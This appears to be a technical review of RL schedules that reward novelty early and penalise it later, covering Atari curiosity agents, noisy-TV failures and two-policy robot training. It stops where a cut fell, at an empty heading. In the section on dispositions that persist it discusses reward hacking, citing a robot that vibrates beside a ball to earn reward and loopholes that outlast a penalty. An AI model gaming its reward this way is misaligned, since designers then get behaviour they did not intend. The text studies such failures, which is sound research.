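# Rewarding novelty early in training and penalising it later: methods, risks and detection

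## What it means to reward novelty first and penalise it later

A reversal schedule trains an AI system in two phases. In the first, the system earns extra reward for reaching situations, or giving answers, unlike those it has met before, because a system that only tries what is familiar may miss the best way of doing its task. In the second, it loses reward for doing so, because a system that still tries unfamiliar things after training is hard to rely on. Versions of the idea appear in game-playing programs, simulated robots, language models and the theory of idealised agents that update their beliefs by the rules of probability. It is an open question whether the second phase removes the effects of the first or whether they persist when the system is in use.

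### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, describes it as a loop. An agent, the program that learns, observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. The agent receives a reward for each action, a number that depends on the action and the situation (the "state") in which the agent took it. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. In a video game, the actions are button presses and the reward may be the change in score. In a language model, the policy is the model's way of choosing words, and the reward may be +1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and −1 for a wrong one.

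The agent does not start out knowing which actions earn reward, and it learns only from the data its own actions produce. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The agent will decide badly if it sees little of its environment, but gathering information means giving up reward it could have had now.

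The simplest remedy is for the agent to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one occasionally. This often works when rewards are frequent. When a game gives a reward only after a long chain of correct moves, the agent needs directed exploration, because random actions almost never complete the chain. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the number of steps random exploration needs in such games grows exponentially with the number of possible states.

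### The bonus and the penalty

The usual way to give exploration a direction is to change the reward. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common form as the task reward plus β times an intrinsic reward, where β is zero or more and designers typically set it by hand and leave it fixed. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight shrink over time. If the weight may also drop below zero, one line covers the whole subject:

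total reward = task reward + b(t) × uncertainty

The added term is a novelty bonus, also called an intrinsic or curiosity reward, when b(t) is positive, and a novelty penalty when b(t) is negative. The schedules discussed here start with b(t) above zero and end with it at zero or below.

Designers need a way to measure the uncertainty term. When an agent can count its attempts, a standard choice is 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried an action in a given state. When there are too many states to count, designers use a stand-in such as random network distillation, which treats one network's error in predicting the output of another, fixed network as a sign of novelty. Designers can also encourage variety without an explicit bonus, for instance by rewarding a language model whenever at least one of its k attempts is correct (pass@k training).

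The same term can be added to the agent's scores for its options instead of to the reward. The agent is optimistic if it scores an uncertain option above its estimated value, so that it tries the option, and pessimistic if it scores the option below that value, so that it avoids it. Where the term goes makes no difference for a single choice, but in a long task, a bonus added to the reward also raises the value of all the earlier actions that lead to the novel state.

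### A choice between two options

Suppose an agent has tried option A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and option B 4 times, with an average of 0.55. Let the uncertainty term for each option be 0.4/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried it.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | 100 | 4 |
| Average reward so far | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.04 | 0.20 |
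| Average plus term (optimism) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Average minus term (pessimism) | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The optimistic agent picks B and the pessimistic agent picks A, on identical data.

The agent's choice can change without the weight on 1/√n changing sign. B scores higher when the weight is above 0.125, and A scores higher when it is below. A's lead is 0.05 when the weight is zero and 0.21 when it is −0.4. An observer who sees an agent abandon B therefore cannot tell from this alone whether the designer has faded the bonus or turned it into a penalty.

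As the optimistic agent keeps trying B, B's uncertainty term shrinks. If B's average stays at 0.55, its score drops below A's after sixteen more tries, and the agent goes back to A. If B instead averages 0.70 over 100 tries, even a pessimistic agent will prefer it, at 0.66 against 0.56. B then survives the later penalty legitimately, and finding options like this is the reason for having an exploring phase. An agent that was pessimistic from the start would have scored B at 0.35 and not tried it again, however good B really was.

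Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied this rule, average plus α/√n, for an agent that must choose from a fixed set of past results and can collect no more. They proved that optimism, pessimism and a neutral α of zero do about equally well in the worst case. Pessimism does well whenever the data contain many tries of at least one good option. Optimism does well in a rarer case, when the data cover all the bad options and leave only good ones uncertain. If chance decides which options have ample data, pessimism has the better mathematical guarantee at least half the time with two options, and nearly always with many. This is a reasonable argument for ending on pessimism, but it applies to an agent that has stopped learning from new experience.

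### Ignorance and noise

Not everything unpredictable is worth exploring. Suppose option A pays either 1 or 0, with a 60% chance of 1. After 4 tries, the agent knows the average payout to within about 0.25 (one standard error), and after 100 tries, to within about 0.05. Researchers call the uncertainty that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty. The next payout is still just as random after 100 tries, and researchers call this irreducible randomness aleatoric uncertainty.

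A count-based term such as 0.4/√n tracks only the first kind. Measures based on prediction error can fail to separate the two. Caron and colleagues explain that the agent may then keep collecting a bonus in places it already understands, because they are noisy. They prove that a bonus based on information gained about the environment does shrink to zero. Although this is an inference and not their result, the same failure should also do harm after a reversal, because a penalty on prediction error would drive the agent away from a noisy situation no matter how well it knew the odds.

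Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, proved that drift in an option's true value makes trying it again more valuable, because old data go stale, while noise in the readings makes it less valuable, because each try teaches less. The proof covers options with normally distributed noise and drift. An agent whose training ended on a fixed penalty for the unfamiliar has no incentive to find out whether the options' values have changed.

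### Fading, reversing and separating

Discussions of "explore first, settle down later" tend to run together three designs that leave quite different things behind in the final policy.

One approach is to fade the bonus to zero. The practical motive is that, where exploration is easy, an overly curious agent does worse than one trained on the task reward alone, as Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) report in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. On the theoretical side, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) note in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that an added bonus can change which policy is best, and that lowering its weight to zero restores the original best policy but leaves part of the training without the bonus's help. The shape of the fade also matters. *CDE* (2025) compared four schedules for a curiosity bonus in language models, and the best was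 a staircase that kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it abruptly. Gradual fades weakened it too soon. Fading the bonus doesn't teach the agent to avoid novelty, because at b(t) = 0 an unfamiliar action earns only its task reward.

Subtracting a novelty bonus instead of adding it does teach agents to avoid the unfamiliar. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) do this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*. Their agents learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, so unlike agents that can still act, they can't discover that they have overrated an action by trying it. The penalty gives them a reason to stay near what the recordings cover. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) applies the same subtraction to a novelty measure first designed as a bonus. Both papers train agents only under the penalty, with no earlier phase that rewards novelty.

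Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a reversal within one policy. They penalise uncertainty, measured by how much several value estimates disagree, with a weight of β − λ. The system learns β during training to cancel its overestimates, while λ declines on a schedule, from 0.5 to 0 in their tests on simulated control tasks. In the notation above, b(t) = λ − β, so the agent receives a bonus only while λ is larger than β. If λ never exceeds β, the early phase is a milder penalty and the run contains no reversal. The schedule raised the average score over twelve tasks from 720 to 744.

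The remaining design trains a separate policy for deployment. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lets an optimistic policy gather data, then trains a new, pessimistic policy on all of it using only the task reward. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) applies a similar design to language models. Its "explorer" models receive a novelty bonus whose weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. A "student" model, which never receives the bonus, learns from at most 500 of the explorers' correct solutions per round before ordinary training on correctness. When Punjwani and Goldblum added the bonus directly to a single model's reward, the model's answers became more varied but it did worse on general-knowledge tests.

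Some methods are intermediate cases. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes an agent that keeps one set of value estimates for task reward and another for exploration, so a designer can switch exploration off at once by setting its weight to zero. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues train a family of policies, from strongly exploring to purely task-driven, inside one neural network because their bonus never fades and the behaviour it produces "cannot be easily turned off". The task-driven policy gets no bonus, but it shares network weights with policies that do.

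When the novelty bonus fades or reverses, the deployed policy is the same one that received the bonus. Full separation passes only data from the explorer to the deployed policy. This removes the most direct way for a habit to carry over, though perhaps not every way, since the data still record the explorer's choices.

### Four ways the first phase could outlast the second

A disposition is a tendency of the trained policy that affects its behaviour even when it receives no reward. Persistence is the share of the first phase's effect on behaviour that remains after a second phase trains against it. If the first phase raises an agent's rate of unfamiliar choices from 10% to 50%, and the second lowers it to 20%, then 10 of the 40 added percentage points remain and persistence is 25%.

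At least four hypothetical mechanisms could produce persistence above zero. Some published evidence bears on each, but none of the works cited for them trained a system on a novelty bonus, then on a novelty penalty, and then followed it into deployment.

The simplest explanation may be that the bonus never reached zero. A count bonus of 1/√n stays above zero after any finite number of visits, and Sobol Mark and colleagues found that practical bonuses kept non-trivial values throughout training and biased the policy. The behaviour would then seem to persist only because the first phase had not ended. This explanation is also the easiest to check, by logging the size of the bonus, setting its weight to zero, training further and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

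A second hypothesis is that the policy has learned a general habit of trying new things. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, show that exploring can become a learned skill. They gave a language model up to three attempts at each task and credited actions in an early attempt for success in later ones, at 60% of full value for the next attempt and 36% for the one after. The trained model explored in its early attempts and used what it found in later ones, without changing its weights at test time. It beat conventionally trained models by 11 to 19 percentage points on three tasks. The training included no novelty bonus. It also included no later penalty, so the experiment leaves open whether a penalty would remove such a habit.

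The agent may also find a loophole in the first phase that is familiar by the second. Earning high measured reward in a way the designers did not intend is known as reward hacking. Forbes and colleagues collect classic cases, including a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A novelty penalty is poorly suited to removing such a trick because it penalises rare behaviour, and a trick that earns high reward is common by the end of an exploring phase. Suppose the loophole has averaged a reward of 0.70 over 10,000 tries and an honest method has averaged 0.75 over 4. With the pessimism term from the earlier example, they score 0.696 and 0.55, so the agent prefers the loophole. This problem arises only if the loophole earns task reward, since one that earned only the novelty bonus would earn less as the bonus faded.

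Finally, the penalty may work only in situations like those in training. In an out-of-distribution situation, meaning one unlike the training data, the novelty measure may fail to detect that anything is new. Rezaeifar and colleagues found that random network distillation separated recorded actions from unrecorded ones too poorly to be useful in their simulated control tasks, and they had to replace it. Even with a perfect measure, the policy usually receives no reward or penalty in deployment, so it relies on what it learned from penalties in training. It may have learned to avoid only the particular unfamiliar actions that were penalised then, not unfamiliar actions in general.

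## Curiosity bonuses in video games that do not fade

In well-documented cases, agents trained on Atari games still seek novelty late in training because they still earn a bonus for it. Many of these agents use random network distillation.

### How random network distillation works

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed a bonus for games in which counting visits is no use, because an agent sees most screens at most once. They relied on the fact that neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. The method has four steps:

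1. Before training, the designers create a "target" network with random weights, which they never change. It turns any game screen into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screen always produces the same list.
2. A second network, the "predictor", produces its own list for each screen the agent reaches.
3. The agent's bonus is the squared difference between the two lists.
4. Training adjusts the predictor to shrink this difference on the screens the agent has visited.

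Suppose the target turns a new screen into (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor gives (0.1, −0.8). The bonus is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. After training on many similar screens, the predictor might give (0.28, −1.15), and the bonus drops to about 0.003.

The method would fail if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, because nothing would then count as new. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured the error on unseen images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so predictors trained in the ordinary way did not generalise too well to detect novelty. A later section describes using the same error as a penalty on language models.

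The size of the error varies between games and during training, so Burda and colleagues kept the bonus on a usable scale by dividing it by a running estimate of how much the agent's total bonuses vary. The bonus the agent receives may therefore shrink more slowly than the error, although this is an inference from the formula and not a result they reported.

### What the agents did in Montezuma's Revenge

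In Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys, opens doors and avoids deadly obstacles in the 24 rooms of the first level. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. Burda and colleagues compared their agent with one that had no bonus and one whose bonus was the error in predicting what the next screen would look like. These are the final average scores in four of the six games they used:

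| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | 3,282 |
| No bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 3,387 |
| Error in predicting the next screen | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 3,246 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 12,327 |

As far as the researchers knew, their method was the first to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Agents rewarded only with the bonus, not the score, still found more than half of the rooms.

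Burda and colleagues also watched what the agents did once they had collected all the reward they could reliably get. The agents often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!. They suggested that dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the predictor's error high.

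Another design choice may have contributed to the skull-jumping. The agents counted future task reward only up to the next "game over", but counted future bonuses beyond it. Burda and colleagues chose this because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies might be too cautious to attempt a difficult manoeuvre. But it also means that an agent has little to lose by dying once it has collected all the reward it can reliably get. The link to skull-jumping is again an inference, since they didn't test what caused it.

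The skull-jumping is a good example of what agents do when a bonus hasn't faded, but it is weak evidence that they acquired a disposition. The observation comes from watching the agents play, without counts, and they were still earning the bonus.

### Attraction to noise

The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen scored 400 in Montezuma's Revenge, far below the agent with no bonus. By the end of training it was moving back and forth between two rooms. In these experiments the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, so an agent standing at the boundary between two rooms could not predict which room it would be in next. Training could not remove this error, so the agent kept earning the bonus.

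Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random images and never leaves. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested a version of it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time with one. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

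The source of surprise doesn't have to be random. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes an agent in a 3D maze that carried a laser-like gadget of no use for its task. The agent kept firing it at the walls instead of searching for the goal. The marks were predictable in theory, but the agent's model didn't capture enough physics to predict them.

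Random network distillation avoids part of the problem, because the predictor doesn't have to guess what will happen next. It only has to copy the target's output for a screen that is already there. But if the screen itself is full of noise, every screen is new. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested this on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. They measured how well a model learned the fixed patterns after 35,000 steps, with lower errors being better:

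| How the agent explored | Error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.35 |
| Bonus for prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the patterns | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation, given only the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Bhaskara and Wang's method | 1.86 |

Random network distillation did slightly better than random movement when its input was the agent's position, but almost as badly as the prediction-error bonus when its input was the noisy patterns. Whether it draws the agent to noise therefore depends on which input the designer chooses.

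Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains another network to estimate how much error will remain however long the model trains, and gives a bonus only for error above that level. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, instead reward improvement. The bonus is the model's expected error before its latest update minus the error after it. The agent gets no bonus on average for watching random static, because the model never gets better at predicting it. Hou and colleagues report more exploration in a maze and higher task rewards in Atari games than earlier methods achieved, but they still describe the noisy-TV problem as open.

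### How a lasting bonus changes the goal

Even a small bonus can change which policy is best if it lasts, as a short calculation shows.

Agents usually discount future rewards. At a discount of 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of its value, a reward two steps away for about 98%, and so on. A bonus of 0.02 on every step, forever, is then worth

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

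If finishing the task gives a single reward of 1 and ends the episode, an agent with a bonus of 0.02 per step and a discount factor of 0.99 does better by never finishing. Exploring for n steps and then finishing is worth 2 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1 for finishing at once, about 1.5 for waiting 69 steps, and closer to 2 the longer the agent waits. Finishing at once and never finishing are worth the same when the bonus is 0.01 per step. With a discount factor of 0.999, this break-even bonus falls to 0.001 per step.

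A temporary bonus does less harm because the agent still finishes, only later. If the bonus runs out after 50 steps, the best plan is to collect it, which is worth 0.79, and then finish, which is worth 0.61 after the delay.

The calculation assumes that finishing ends the bonus. The Montezuma's Revenge agents also counted bonuses they would earn after a game over, so when a game ended they lost only the bonuses they missed while getting back to unfamiliar places.

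In many games, pursuing the curiosity bonus also raises the score. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in their large-scale study, the agents beat random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the method represented the screen. The researchers suggest this is because game designers use new scenery to lead players forward. The agents also learned to avoid dying, since a new game starts in a place they already know well. But in some games they did worse than random play. When the researchers put curiosity-trained agents on both sides of Pong, with no reward for winning, the rallies grew longer until they broke the game's emulator.

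Forbes and colleagues keep a bonus without changing the goal by converting it into a potential-based reward. Each situation has a number, its potential, and at each step the agent earns the change in potential, adjusted for the discount. When the agent leaves a novel situation, it loses what it gained by entering, so it can't accumulate bonus by lingering or going in circles. They prove that the converted bonus doesn't change the set of best policies in tasks that end.

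Even routine adjustments to the reward can change what the agent is trained to do. In tests of a similar approach on Montezuma's Revenge, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops the usual cap of 1 on each task reward. With the cap, a reward of 2,000 counts the same as one of 1,000, so the agent has no reason to go for the larger one first.

### Skipping the most informative action

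A bonus can also fail at its purpose of making the agent learn. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* using a hypothetical machine with an alarm. The alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display goes dark. Play reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps the display on. The display responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. In both modes the agent can observe the alarm if it rings.

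Inspecting is more informative than playing. An agent that inspects loses nothing by missing the display, because it knows the rule and could produce equivalent outputs by tossing coins. An agent that plays can't work out what it would have learned by inspecting, because however long the alarm stays silent, it may still ring later.

Viteri and colleagues worked out which policies would earn the most from various bonuses, assuming perfect optimisation. Three common types of bonus favour play:

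- **Counting.** The bonus for an observation is 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has now appeared. After inspection the agent sees almost nothing but zeros. Over 64 observations, it earns a total of roughly 15, against about 23 for an agent that keeps the display varied. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus over 64 or more observations skips inspection.
- **Surprise.** The agent earns more for observations it considered unlikely. The display supplies these forever, though it has nothing left to teach. The best policies skip inspection at every discount between 0 and 1.
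- **Empowerment.** The agent earns more when its actions have more influence on what it will observe. The display responds to buttons only in play mode, so the best policies again skip inspection.

An information-gain bonus rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about which kind of machine it has. This bonus favours inspection at every discount factor below 1, but not when the agent adds it up over an infinite future without discounting. Every policy then earns exactly two bits in total, because even an agent that only waits approaches certainty.

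Bonuses for changing one's beliefs can fail in another way. In a second example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. If the bonus is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first action earns 1.875, while the second earns 1 for each bit, or 3 in total. The agent therefore prefers the action that teaches it less, because that action changes its beliefs more often.

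These results concern the best possible policies in examples the researchers constructed, and a trained agent might not find those policies. More reassuringly, if the agent considers only a finite number of possible worlds and gives each a nonzero probability, total information gain without discounting always ranks a more informative policy above a less informative one.

A later penalty would not repair the damage, because it would discourage the agent from going back to look for the answer. This goes beyond what Viteri and colleagues prove, as they don't study schedules that change the bonus.

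### Lowering the bonus when it gets in the way

Designers who want to fade a bonus have to decide when. According to *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work on bonuses doesn't fully address how their weight should change during training. The paper uses an evolutionary search to find schedules. Chen and colleagues instead make the weight depend on how well the agent is doing.

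Their method, EIPO, looks for the policy with the highest sum of task reward and bonus, subject to a constraint: it must earn as much task reward as the best policy that ignores the bonus. Since nobody knows that policy's score in advance, EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The main policy's reward is

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

where α is zero or more. If the main policy earns less task reward than the comparison policy, α goes up and the bonus matters less. If it earns more, α goes down. Relative to the task reward, the bonus has a weight of 1/(1 + α), so raising α from 0 to 4 cuts the weight to a fifth. The weight can approach zero but never go below it, which means that EIPO can fade a bonus but can't turn it into a penalty.

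Chen and colleagues first tried this in a small maze with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Objects appeared in new random places in the corridor in every episode, so it never stopped being novel. An agent with an ordinary random network distillation bonus did worse than one with no bonus, and EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the reward, and rose after about a million steps.

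They then ran the methods on 61 Atari games and estimated the probability that each would outscore an agent trained on task reward alone:

| Method | Probability of beating task reward alone |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random network distillation | 0.49 |
| The same, with task rewards rescaled | 0.54 |
| Rescaled, with the bonus fading on a fixed schedule | 0.57 |
| EIPO | 0.65 |

Across all the games, the ordinary bonus was no better than having none. The fixed fade helped a little, but EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating it. One reason may be that the best time to fade differs between games. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell. In Carnival, the bonus's weight increased near the end of training, and the agent's score jumped at the same time.

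The evidence for EIPO is less clear in the games that need exploration most. In games where the ordinary bonus beat task reward alone, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than the other methods' scores, but the margins of error were wide enough that the difference could be chance. The gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with another curiosity bonus.

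EIPO's constraint applies only to the score. An agent that jumps over skulls after collecting all the reward it can get may lose almost no task reward, and the constraint would then do little to raise α. A designer who wants predictable behaviour as well as a high score would need to measure predictability separately.

### Behaviours that disappeared during training

In the examples so far, behaviour continued because the bonus did, but there is evidence that behaviours learned from curiosity can also vanish while the bonus is still on. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues at DeepMind trained two simulated robots for 100,000 episodes each, with prediction error as the only reward.

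The first robot, an arm with two cubes, began by pushing the cubes around, and by about 25,000 episodes it could reliably lift one. At around 40,000 episodes it was carrying cubes out of the workspace, at 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began moving both at once. The second robot, a humanoid, learned to stay upright, then to walk, balance on one foot, catch itself when falling backwards and sit down.

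In DeepMind's summary of the work, Groth and colleagues write that these behaviours "are not persistent". As the arm keeps lifting a cube, its model gets better at predicting the result, so lifting earns less reward. Training then shifts the policy towards a behaviour that earns more, and this overwrites the old one.

To keep the behaviours, the researchers had to save copies of the policy, one every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it call on five of the saved copies, chosen at random, as ready-made skills. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 sped up learning about as much as extra rewards designed by hand for the task.

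This counts against the idea that an agent keeps whatever it learns from a novelty bonus. Here, training on a changing reward erased specific skills without any penalty. But those skills were particular ways of earning the bonus, such as lifting a cube. Because the bonus never ended, the general tendency to move on to something new stayed useful throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether that tendency would fade too. After about 70,000 episodes the humanoid also returned to earlier behaviours such as balancing, with variations, so it may not have lost everything it had stopped doing. Groth and colleagues mention that a policy trained on a task after a curiosity phase might remain biased towards exploration, but they did not measure this.

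Some skills learned through curiosity carry over to new situations. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved them to other levels. The agents had a clear advantage over untrained ones in the second level, which looks similar. In the third, which has a night-time colour scheme, one of the two versions they tested kept some of its advantage and the other kept none. The agents still earned the curiosity bonus in the new levels, so the test shows that their skills transferred, but not that they would have kept exploring without the bonus.

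## Robot control: exploring with optimism, retraining with pessimism

In the video-game experiments, the policy that earned the curiosity bonus was usually the one that researchers tested. Some researchers in robot control instead use two policies, one to explore and one to deploy. Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who tested their version only in simulation, call it "offline-to-online-to-offline" learning. Offline training uses a fixed set of recorded experience, while online training lets the agent act and record more.

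### How the method works

1. If there are recordings of the task, such as demonstrations, an exploration policy trains on them. Its reward is the task reward plus a novelty bonus from random network distillation.
2. The explorer acts in the environment for a fixed number of steps, up to 4 million in these experiments. It saves every step and keeps training on the old and new data together.
3. When the steps run out, the designers create a second policy with new random weights. It trains on all the saved data with a pessimistic algorithm, using only the task reward, and takes no actions in the environment while it trains.
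4. The designers deploy the second policy.

The second policy needs pessimism because it can't correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action. Ordinary value-based training is especially prone to such overestimates because it scores each situation by the highest-rated action available there, even if no one has tried that action.

In most of the experiments the pessimistic algorithm is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids the problem by using only recorded actions. It estimates the value V of a situation from the estimated values Q of the actions recorded there, giving more weight to errors where Q is higher than V. Suppose half the recorded actions are worth 1 and half are worth 0. If errors where Q is higher than V count nine times as much as errors where Q is lower, V is 0.9, close to the value of the best recorded action, while a plain average would be 0.5.

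The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by e^((Q − V)/β), where β is a setting. With β at 0.5, an action worth 1 gets about seven times the weight of an action worth 0. IQL is pessimistic in a looser sense than methods that subtract a penalty, because it doesn't score untried actions.

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), which argued earlier for separating exploration from exploitation, suggests that pessimism is unnecessary if the data cover enough situations. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested this on two tasks by replacing IQL with TD3, a standard algorithm without pessimism. On the same data, TD3's value estimates exploded and it produced no useful policy. Their explorers had encountered more situations than agents without a bonus, but evidently not enough for these environments.

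### The wall and the apple

A small example shows why the two policies can differ so much. An agent gets a single reward of 1 for reaching an apple on the other side of a wall. It starts with 100 recorded attempts that all take the long way over the wall, although there is a much shorter way under it.

An agent that trains on the recordings and then continues online with IQL stays close to the route it has learned. With a count-based bonus of weight 5, the agent explores widely and sometimes reaches the apple by going under the wall. But it performs worse than the agent without a bonus, because much of the space is still unexplored and exploring it yields more reward than reaching the apple. With a bonus this large, the best policy doesn't head for the apple.

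The bonus would take a very long time to fade. A bonus of 5/√n falls to 0.01, the break-even level calculated earlier for finishing a task, only after 250,000 tries of the same action in the same place.

The second policy, trained on the same data without the bonus, takes the shortest route under the wall, which no single attempt in the data followed from start to finish. Value-based training can combine pieces of different attempts because it values each step by where it leads, not by how the whole attempt turned out.

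### Results on simulated robots

Sobol Mark and colleagues added their method to IQL and to Cal-QL, another algorithm that trains offline and then continues online. They tested both on three tasks for a robot hand and three versions of a kitchen task, in which a robot arm handles several household objects in sequence. A score of 100 is roughly full success:

| Task | IQL | IQL with the method | Cal-QL | Cal-QL with the method |
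|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: move a ball | 23 | 61 | 12 | 26 |
| Hand: open a door | 84 | 94 | 87 | 91 |
| Hand: turn a pen | 97 | 97 | 74 | 96 |
| Kitchen, "partial" data | 85 | 99 | 85 | 72 |
| Kitchen, "mixed" data | 63 | 85 | 71 | 69 |
| Kitchen, "complete" data | 48 | 70 | 65 | 97 |
| Average | 66.7 | 84.3 | 65.6 | 75.0 |

The average gains are 26% over IQL and 14% over Cal-QL. The Cal-QL comparison is weaker because scores fell on two of the three kitchen tasks. It also uses only 250,000 online steps, since Cal-QL nearly reaches the maximum score with the usual 1 to 4 million.

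The gains over IQL were larger on three harder tasks, where the researchers had removed important parts of the recorded data. In one, a hand had to hammer in a nail, but the demonstrations stopped at about the moment it grasped the hammer. IQL scored 6 and the two-policy method 104. In another, a four-legged "ant" had to cross a maze, but the recordings left out the area around the goal. IQL scored 0 and the two-policy method 21. The third task used the same maze but replaced the ant with a simple moving point. IQL scored 127 and the two-policy method 217, but a single TD3 policy that kept its novelty bonus scored slightly higher, at 233, so using two separate policies is not always necessary.

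The largest reported gain, 165%, comes from two walking and running tasks with rare rewards and no recorded data. The base algorithm, RLPD, learns online and never reached the goal on either task by itself. With a novelty bonus, it reached the goal 18% of the time on one task and 37% on the other. The two-policy method raised these rates to 48% and 98%. The 165% gain is the increase in the average rate from 27.5% for RLPD with a bonus to 73% for the two-policy method.

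Dropping the bonus may not account for all of that gain. On these tasks, the researchers also trained the final policy more often on the rare steps that earned a reward, which they found can help when successes are scarce.

### Dropping the bonus or starting afresh?

Sobol Mark and colleagues' evidence that practical bonuses don't fade to zero comes from two tasks, the ant maze with missing data and the ball-moving task. In the ant maze, the average bonus rose during training, possibly because the ant kept reaching new parts of the maze, though the researchers did not test this. If an agent's bonus is rising, the agent is still in its first phase, however long it has trained.

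However, the second policy also starts with new weights, so the bonus is not the only difference between the two. New weights could help by removing primacy bias, the excessive influence of early data on a network. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this effect in agents of this kind in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after training on almost a million new steps.

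In another experiment, Nikishin and colleagues updated an agent nine times per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its data to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were good enough, but the first agent could no longer learn from them. They therefore proposed periodically resetting some or all of a network's layers while keeping the data. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised a typical score from 501 to 656. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in language models, where pretraining plays the role of the early data.

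To separate the two explanations, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained another policy from new random weights on the explorer's data, but kept the bonus in its reward, frozen as it stood at that point in exploration. If primacy bias explained the gain, this policy should have done about as well as the one trained without the bonus. It did much worse, so new weights alone can't account for the improvement.

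Reusing old weights may still do some harm in itself. The researchers also trained a series of deployable policies at different points during exploration, and compared starting each one from scratch with starting it from the previous one's weights. In the ant maze, starting from scratch worked significantly better. None of these policies received a bonus, so a bonus in their own reward can't explain the difference.

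None of these tests continues training the explorer's own weights without the bonus, which is the case that matters most for a reversal schedule. Comparing the resulting policy with one trained from scratch on the same data would directly estimate how much the explorer's habits persist. Because the method discards the explorer, its success doesn't show whether those habits would have survived.

### What a fresh policy removes, and what it can't

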